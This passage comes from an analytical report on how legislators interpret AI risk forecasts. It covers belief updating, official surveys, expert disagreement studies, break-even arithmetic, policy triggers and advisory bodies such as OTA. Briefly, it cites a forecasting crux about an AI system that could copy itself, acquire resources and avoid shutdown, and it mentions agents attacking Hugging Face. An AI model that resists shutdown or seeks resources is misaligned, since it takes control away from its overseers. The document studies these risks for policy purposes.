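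Lee's result also does not mean that evidence brings politicians closer together. Suppose one legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and another puts it at 40%. Both read about an incident that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The incident doubles the odds for each of them, so their estimates rise to about 9.5% and 57%. Neither has shown any bias, but the gap between them has grown from 35 points to almost 48.

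A larger change in a legislator's estimate does not necessarily have a larger effect on the vote. If a proposed rule has a break-even probability of 8%, only the first legislator has a new reason to support it, although her estimate rose by less than five points. The second already had enough reason to vote for it. A study would miss this difference if it measured only average changes in belief, and counting only votes would not show that the second legislator had learned anything.

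### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from US counties, towns and cities about AI, questioning 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their findings, reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, are now dated.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
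| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| It will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Officials became more worried and more willing to regulate within a year. The survey cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, from the effects of the expert warnings and news coverage that officials would also have seen that spring, because officials were not randomly assigned to hear about ChatGPT.

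Across the two surveys, the parties disagreed more about policies than about AI's likely effects. If that still holds, a better forecast would settle only part of their dispute. The 2022 results conflict with those of Jacobson and colleagues, who asked state legislators a few months earlier whether to start regulating AI immediately and found no significant party difference. Their sample was much smaller, though, and whether to start now or wait is a different question from whether the government should regulate at all.

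Just over half of the local officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they did. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers. Officials who have no firm view may be easier to persuade than the Danish councillors, who had been arguing about private schools for years. But the survey included no question about when AGI would arrive, so it offers no direct evidence of how officials respond to forecasts of that date.

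### A test with two AI forecasts

To find out what politicians do when AI experts contradict each other, a researcher could combine these methods. Ege Erdil's and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts of an intelligence explosion before 2029, about 20% and over 50%, would suit the purpose because they concern the same event and date. State legislators could first give their own estimates, then see one of five versions of the evidence:

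| What the group sees | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| No forecast | Whether answers change merely because the survey asks twice |
| Erdil's forecast and reasons | The effect of a cautious forecast alone |
| Kokotajlo's forecast and reasons | The effect of an alarming forecast alone |
| Both | What legislators do with the conflict |
| Both, with the crux between them | Whether explaining the disagreement helps |

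Members of the fourth group might split the difference and answer around 35%, or they might each adopt the forecast that suits their existing views, so that half say 20% and half say 50%. Both patterns produce the same average, so the researcher would also have to examine the spread of answers. Other members might decide that the experts know nothing and either keep their original estimates or say they don't know, so the survey should allow "don't know" as an answer.

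Labels matter as much here as they did in Denmark. An experiment could tell some legislators who employs Erdil and Kokotajlo and show others only "Forecaster A" and "Forecaster B". If the parties reacted differently only when they saw the affiliations, this would show that legislators were judging the forecasters more than the arguments.

The survey should then ask about an inexpensive measure, such as reporting safety incidents, and an expensive one, such as a pause. Legislators who respond to conflicting forecasts by postponing everything would become less willing to support either. Those who weigh costs against probabilities might still support incident reporting and reject only the pause. With permission from the legislature's leaders, the researcher could also track which AI bills members cosponsor over the next session, because supporting a bill in a survey doesn't commit them to anything.

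The hardest part would be finding enough legislators. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 60%, the researcher would need about 385 people in each group, or more than 1,900 in all. That is about a quarter of all state legislators. Jacobson and colleagues heard from 129 offices, enough for about 26 in each group. Local officials might be easier to recruit, but in Hatz's surveys 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

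Zelizer's approach could avoid this problem. All 76 legislators he asked for a meeting agreed, probably because he worked inside the legislature. By using 16 bills, he got more than 1,200 observations from them. A researcher on a legislature's staff could do the same with about a dozen disputed forecasts on subjects such as jobs, cyberattacks and automated research. Each legislator would see one expert's view on some randomly chosen forecasts and two opposing views on the rest.

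## Forecasts designed for decisions

A legislator who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may still not know how to vote on a particular bill, because the figure doesn't show whether the bill would lower the risk, or lower it enough to outweigh the bill's drawbacks. Forecasters have tried several ways to make their estimates more useful for such decisions, but some critics think lawmakers should disregard extinction probabilities.

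### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, make the critics' case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't object to academics or companies forecasting extinction. But they think a government that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting open AI models, must be able to explain why to the people affected. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that none works for extinction caused by AI.

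The simplest way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, called a reference class. To estimate the risk that AI will cause human extinction, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

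A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Scientists have never directly observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Even the *Reactor Safety Study* drew on records of how often pumps and valves failed. Whether AI causes extinction depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

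That leaves personal judgement, which people may trust if the forecaster has a good record. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record could show who is better at estimating such rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster scored higher.

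Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Nobody could ask 1,000 questions about rare AI disasters and wait for the answers, so the objection holds for extinction, but it is weaker for rare events in general.

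*Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that forecasters can assign probabilities only to events they have thought of, and that some of the ways AI could cause a disaster may not have occurred to anyone.

### Rejecting a bill also takes a view of the risk

Hickman's main reply, in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), is that a legislature that rejects a safety bill as too expensive has also made a judgement about the danger. Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, so she has a professional interest in the subject. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too, since they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much.

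One of Hickman's examples shows, partly by accident, why numbers help. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. The mistake is Hickman's, but nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

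People can sometimes decide without any estimate. According to a reply to *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, an essay about a much broader ethical question, people don't have to choose between explicit numbers and gut feelings that imply them. Someone who cannot judge the consequences can suspend judgement and decide for other reasons. For example, a legislator might oppose a bill because it violates free speech. But if the bill is meant only to prevent a catastrophe and the main objection is its cost, she can hardly weigh the two without some idea of how likely the catastrophe is.

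Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an estimate has no authority without reasons to support it, but this is an argument for showing the reasons and giving a wide range. They advise governments to choose policies that suit many estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Taken literally, this advice requires policies to have a break-even probability of zero. Some disclosure rules might qualify because they have other benefits, but a measure whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe would not.

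### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger, Hickman and colleagues, describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to bring forecasters to agreement through debate. The study recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met on video calls.

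Sceptical and concerned participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours and went from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

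Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. The researchers therefore looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030, and collected forecasts on 33 of them. For each crux C, a participant's present estimate of catastrophe, U, has to be a weighted average of what she would believe after each possible answer:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C happens) + P(not C) × P(U if C does not happen)

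The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely by 2030, and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's estimate. On average, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap in estimates of catastrophe between a typical sceptic and concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

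That 5% understates how much the sceptics might learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. A low estimate therefore makes every crux look weak in advance, even one that would raise the sceptic's estimate a lot if the result were unexpected. The researchers also asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would move either group. The sceptics mostly said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour rather than to theory. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a demonstration, although it did not show that the agents could survive an attempted shutdown.

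Several popular subjects were poor cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of catastrophe in response to short-term economic growth or a government requirement to test models. A committee could spend a hearing on AI's effect on growth without learning anything that these forecasters thought relevant to extinction.

The groups were closer on other questions. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics' estimate also rose to 1% when the question was whether more than 60% of people would die within some five-year period before 2100. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

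### What newer panels add

Those estimates date from the spring after ChatGPT's release. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a less extreme catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute asked experts for separate estimates under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

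| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers in May and June 2026. The estimated risk by 2100 is five times higher if AI advances quickly, so a risk forecast can depend heavily on a timeline forecast. The answers can't show whether the experts of 2026 are more worried than those of 2023, because the two groups forecast different events.

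Superforecasters sometimes rate an AI risk as more likely than experts do. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. A lawmaker who wants a forecast that both superforecasters and experts accept could start with harms of this size.

The exact question matters in these surveys too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, first reported one result as a plain probability, although the question had asked members to predict what other members would conclude. The institute reworded the result after critics objected. Besides a date and a defined harm, an extinction probability needs stated evidence and assumptions about how people will use AI, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026).

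### A hypothetical measure

A committee may still want one number. Suppose a legislator has only the two medians from the 2023 experiment, 20% and 0.12%. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%. Forecasters often average the odds instead. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product, is about 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%.

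The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the two groups is right and considers each equally likely to be. It barely changes with the sceptics' level of confidence. If they had said 0.012%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.5%. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on very small probabilities, which are the hardest to check.

Pooling forecasts has worked on short-term questions. On the first 38 questions settled from the 2022 tournament, the participants' median forecasts were considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. This supports combining many people's estimates, but it does not show how to combine the forecasts of two opposed camps on extinction.

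The legislator may not need to combine them. Suppose a measure costs C, and would cut the probability of a loss L by a fraction r. It is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above

p* = C / (r × L)

If a measure costs $5 billion and cuts the probability of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth, its break-even probability is $5 billion divided by $1 trillion (a tenth of the loss), or 0.5%. An equally effective version that costs $0.5 billion breaks even at 0.05%.

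| Probability of the loss | Expected benefit | Worth $5 billion? | Worth $0.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | $1.2 billion | No | Yes |
| 1.7% (geometric mean of odds) | $17 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 10% (arithmetic mean) | About $100 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 20% (concerned group) | $200 billion | Yes | Yes |

The groups disagree about the expensive measure, but both would support the cheap one. Which of the two averages lawmakers use makes no difference for either measure, but it would for one that costs, say, $50 billion, which breaks even at 5%.

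The example applies forecasts about the end of civilisation to a loss of only $10 trillion, less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. If the loss were large enough, even the sceptics would pay for the expensive measure, and if it were infinite, any probability above zero would justify any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

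It also leaves out when the loss would occur. If the loss came in 50 years and the legislator discounted it by 3% a year, it would count as about $2.3 trillion today. The break-even probabilities would rise to 2.2% and 0.22%, and the sceptics would reject both measures.

The assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth is as uncertain as the forecasts. If the measure cut the risk by only a hundredth, each break-even probability would be ten times higher. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development makes extinction more likely, no estimate of the risk could justify restricting it on these grounds. The example also omits the benefits of AI that a measure might delay, the smaller harms it might prevent, and who would pay. Even so, a legislator may find it easier to decide whether the risk is above 0.5% than to choose between 0.12% and 20%.

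### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A legislature needs conditional forecasts to estimate how much a measure would help. These forecasts give the probability of an event if another event occurs or a policy is adopted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models, recommends more of them. It argues that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a 20% chance of some event gives them little information about how any action would change that chance.

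Conditional forecasts are easy to misread. In the 2023 experiment, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 9% if a six-month pause in AI development took place and about 22% if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants treated each condition as a clue about what else would be true. For example, a world that agrees to a pause probably takes other precautions too. A campaigner who cited these forecasts as evidence that a pause would cut the risk by more than half could therefore be overstating its effect. Conversely, good rules could look dangerous if governments adopted strict rules only after alarming events.

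A committee could reduce this problem by asking forecasters to estimate the risk in two worlds that are identical until the vote. In one, the bill passes by a single vote, as Safeguard did in the Senate in 1969, and in the other it fails by one. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) took a related approach in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveying 24 American experts to find the legal and policy measures most likely to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.

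The most useful example so far is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year.

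*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the specialists' forecasts fell almost back to the original level when they assumed safeguards such as mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and protections built into AI models. It adds that models had already reached some of the abilities in question. These figures are still expert judgements, but a legislator can see which danger they describe, what would increase it and which law might reduce it.

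A later experiment suggests that new evidence can bring such forecasters closer to agreement. A group called Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. After they had also seen each other's forecasts, the range of their estimates narrowed notably. A legislature can pay for trials like this one, although no trial can show what will happen in 2100.

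### Dates and triggers

A dated indicator is a forecast that people can check soon enough to act on. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the public 2037.

A law could use the same event as a trigger, for example by requiring outside audits once an independent evaluator confirms that a model has passed the eight-hour mark. Legislators who expect that in 2028 and those who expect it in 2037 could both support the law, because the audits would begin whenever it happened. Congress would also have written the rules before it needed them, which matters because it left for an election campaign within days of the insiders' warnings in September 2026.

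Choosing a trigger is difficult. When METR added a single new model in May 2026, its figure for the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% success doubled from about an hour and a half to about three hours. A trigger set at three hours would have taken effect immediately. Companies can also train models to do well on a known test, or keep a model internal after it passes.

A forecast question can also be worded too narrowly. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A law with a similar gap might not take effect in the emergency it was meant for.

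RAND's review suggests two more triggers: AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. The nearest public figure for automated research is Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. The review recommends matching the trigger to the policy, with demonstrated abilities triggering security rules and observed effects on jobs triggering help for workers.

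But the review warns against automatic tripwires. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as professional examinations, without much change in policy, and people disagree about what a milestone means once AI has reached it. It therefore recommends triggers that make officials reassess their plans. Reassessment is safer for drastic measures such as a pause, because a faulty test could set off an automatic pause by mistake. For inexpensive measures such as audits, an automatic trigger seems better, since a reassessment that needs another vote in Congress could easily come too late.

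### Keeping score

Public track records would help lawmakers decide whose short-term forecasts to trust. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while experts in the field had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

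Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology, so their overall accuracy was almost the same. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy on these questions was also not consistently related to how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A committee could reasonably use the scores to choose a witness on next year's AI capabilities, but the scores would not help it choose one on extinction.

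People who fear AI can also have good short-term records. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something like human extinction. The group's median forecasts of AI's performance on research tasks were mostly accurate.

Congress could keep such a record for its own witnesses. A clerk could score Daniel Kokotajlo's 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, but not Jack Clark's forecast, because it had no probability. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Kokotajlo's score would therefore not measure his skill, and committees would need many forecasts from each witness.

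They would also have to choose useful questions. Members of Congress had little need, for example, for a forecast of whether a federal law regulating AI would come before 2026 when only 26 days of 2025 were left. The consensus forecast at that point on a public site, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, was a 1% chance.

### What "very likely" means

Some expert bodies express probabilities in words instead of precise numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches a fixed range to each phrase, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. It rates its confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. AI forecasts badly need a similar confidence rating, because a 5% risk that an insurer calculates from thousands of accidents is much better supported than a 5% risk of extinction that a researcher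 estimates by intuition.

Readers often misunderstand the scale. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, people tended to interpret the panel's phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. They did better when the numbers appeared next to the words. Specialists also disagree about what ordinary probability phrases mean. In a test whose results Hickman reproduces, 23 NATO officers assigned very different probabilities to the same phrases.

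How a lawmaker interprets a verbal forecast about AI could change their vote. In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found it "highly likely" that AI would not cause an existential disaster within ten years. A peer who takes "highly likely" to mean 99% would see a 1% risk of disaster, while one who takes it to mean 80% would see a 20% risk.

Numbers do not remove the problem entirely. Lina Khan, then the head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But because Khan gave a number, everyone could see what she meant and disagree with her about whether 15% was a lot.

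### What governments have asked for

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring federal agencies to assess the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) prepared the assessment, which covers AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It does not focus on probabilities, so a member who wanted to compare the risk from AI with a bill's break-even probability would probably have needed another source.

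In January 2026 Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu joined security and AI experts at a meeting on possible warning signs of AGI and on "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whichever forecast turns out to be right (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Six months later Lieu was promoting the Kill Switch Act, but there is no evidence that the meeting led to it. According to RAND's review, officials rarely build forecasts into their planning unless someone senior directs them to.

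## Advisory bodies for legislatures

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often took advice on a research programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as its own source of technical advice, but closed it in 1995. Members now hear about AI largely from the companies that build it. Since the warnings of September 2026, several people have proposed reopening OTA or creating a new body for AI.

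### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The House and Senate took turns supplying the board's chair, and the board appointed OTA's director for up to six years. A committee chair could request a study, and the board decided whether OTA should carry it out. *The Assessment Process*, OTA's own account, reports that most requests came from a committee's chair and senior minority member together. At a hearing, by contrast, the chair can pick most of the witnesses.

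For each major study, OTA assembled a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA wanted a wide range of views and did not try to get members to agree. Its own staff wrote the report and were responsible for its conclusions, so a dissenter could influence the text but not block it. More outside experts then reviewed the draft, and the board authorised its release. OTA had a staff of about 200, but nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in its panels and workshops.

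OTA's reports set out policy options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this suited members who did not want to be told what to do. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history last updated in 2020, quotes him contrasting OTA with the National Academies, which usually bring experts together to produce a consensus recommendation. An OTA-style report could compare what a 90-day wait between AI models would achieve if companies automate AI research in 2028 with what it would achieve if they do so in 2040, leaving members to decide which date to plan for.

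OTA's board could also issue subpoenas by majority vote. If all 12 members voted, a majority had to include someone from each party. Subpoena power would be useful for getting evidence from AI companies.

### A study of Reagan's missile shield

In 1984 OTA became involved in another dispute about missile defence. President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from ballistic missiles with weapons that nobody had yet built. The physicist Ashton Carter studied the plan for OTA. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later said that in OTA's view the technology "wouldn't work as claimed".

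Experts from the SDI programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review it. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence and accused some of OTA's staff of wanting to discredit SDI. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

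A senator who could not judge the physics had little reason to trust either set of reviewers. One set worked on weapons or on the programme itself, and OTA's director, whose office was under attack, had picked the other. OTA offered options rather than recommendations, but that did not help much either, because a weapon's supporters will take a finding that it will not work as a recommendation against it, whatever options follow.

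The Heritage Foundation had generally praised quality control at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but it was most concerned about work the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Its main example was the study of the Strategic Defense Initiative. If the board did not review that study, OTA missed a chance to make Republicans share responsibility for it. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, although the collapse of the Soviet Union also removed much of the reason to build it.

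### Why Congress closed it

The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 wanted a smaller government, including a smaller Congress. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated the work of other agencies, though he admitted that it had "done a good job". Representative Amo Houghton proposed cutting OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service, but his proposal did not become law. Many Republicans also suspected OTA of bias. Democrats had controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so the House committee chairs who requested its studies had all been Democrats.

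Supporters and critics complained that OTA was too slow. A full assessment took one to two years, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA also gave briefings and wrote shorter papers, but in its early years critics complained that it produced too many of those.

The outside panels and reviews that made reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) trustworthy also contributed to their delays. An assessment of automated AI research that began in January 2027 would arrive between January 2028 and January 2029 on OTA's old timetable. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Senate there was about a 50% chance that companies would have automated AI research by the end of 2028.

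The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was not well placed to give early warnings either. Gregory Kunkle argues in a 1995 history (abstract in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*) that Congress controlled OTA so tightly that it mostly answered requests instead of watching for new dangers. The board's power to stop embarrassing studies also let it stop early ones.

### Who advises Congress now

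The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mainly audits federal programmes, but in 2001 Congress asked it to try technology assessment. By April 2020 it had published 16 assessments. In 2019 GAO created a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace the Office of Technology Assessment.

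Committees also need people who can use the advice. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. According to a 2018 study by R Street, a think tank, Senator Ron Johnson compared most of his colleagues to Gilligan, the hapless sailor in an old television comedy, and said, "There aren't a whole lot of professors."

Companies are willing to fill the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, though not all of it concerned AI. By comparison, OTA's last full budget was about $45 million in today's money.

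Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to do this, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount, as Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported. Zach Graves, who has long studied the question, thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year, so $6 million would cover little beyond setting it up.

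Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has proposed reviving OTA. His 2019 bill would have let every member request an assessment, according to Martin (2019), *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment*. That would have weakened the chairs' control but could have left OTA with far more requests than it could handle. Takano's office said in late 2025 that it planned to introduce legislation again. Republican Thom Tillis sponsored an earlier Senate version, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Offer Bill to Revive Office of Tech Assessment*, but he is retiring.

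Other proposals would build on what Congress already has. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a federal commission, published a draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), to make GAO's science team permanent, and invited members to sponsor it. Its companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a congressional science adviser, as the 2019 review had recommended. That September, Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) still urged Congress to rebuild OTA. Revival efforts produced letters and drafts in 2025 and 2026 but have not created an office.

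### Three newer designs

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not control the text. The published list of nominating countries includes China and Britain but not the United States. Like OTA's reports, it contains no policy recommendations.

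The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has members from every region. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The report's central warning was that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also covers subjects such as farming, education and culture, so legislators interested in AGI timelines would find them in only one part of the report.

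Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, a panel of members that Congress sets up for a particular subject. Solender reported in September 2026 that Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to create one if his party won the House. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls for a joint select committee, with members from both chambers, because it considers automated AI research a serious and urgent danger.

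| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Proposed select committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members? | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisers; a separate team writes | The UN General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General | Normally party leaders, who choose politicians; the chair then invites experts |
| How does dissent appear? | In the text, usually without naming or counting each side | The panel's announcement mentions no individual dissents | Members can normally attach minority views |
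| How often does it report? | January 2025, then February 2026 | Yearly, with shorter briefs on urgent subjects | Congress would decide |
| Whom does it serve? | Policymakers in any country | All UN governments | One chamber, or both if it is joint |

Only the select committee would be part of a legislature. Its members could hold hearings on a bill before Congress and question a forecaster directly, but a senator cannot ask the UN panel to study the Kill Switch Act.

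### How the safety report handles the pace of AI

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, present four scenarios for 2030 and call all of them plausible:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
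| Progress slows | A useful assistant | The discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing |

The scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, have no probabilities attached. They give a legislator reason to plan for more than one future. But to decide how much to spend on preparing for the last scenario, she would need to know whether it has a 2% chance or a 40% chance.

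In one important dispute, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts started at 20%. The increase suggests that AI's performance on such projects is a crux of the dispute, and it gives a committee something specific to watch for.

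Elsewhere the writers often say that "experts disagree" and describe each side, for example on whether energy and data shortages will slow progress. This is fairer than claiming a consensus that does not exist, but it does not show whether the experts are evenly split or a handful disagree with everyone else. Judith Curry made the same complaint about climate hearings.

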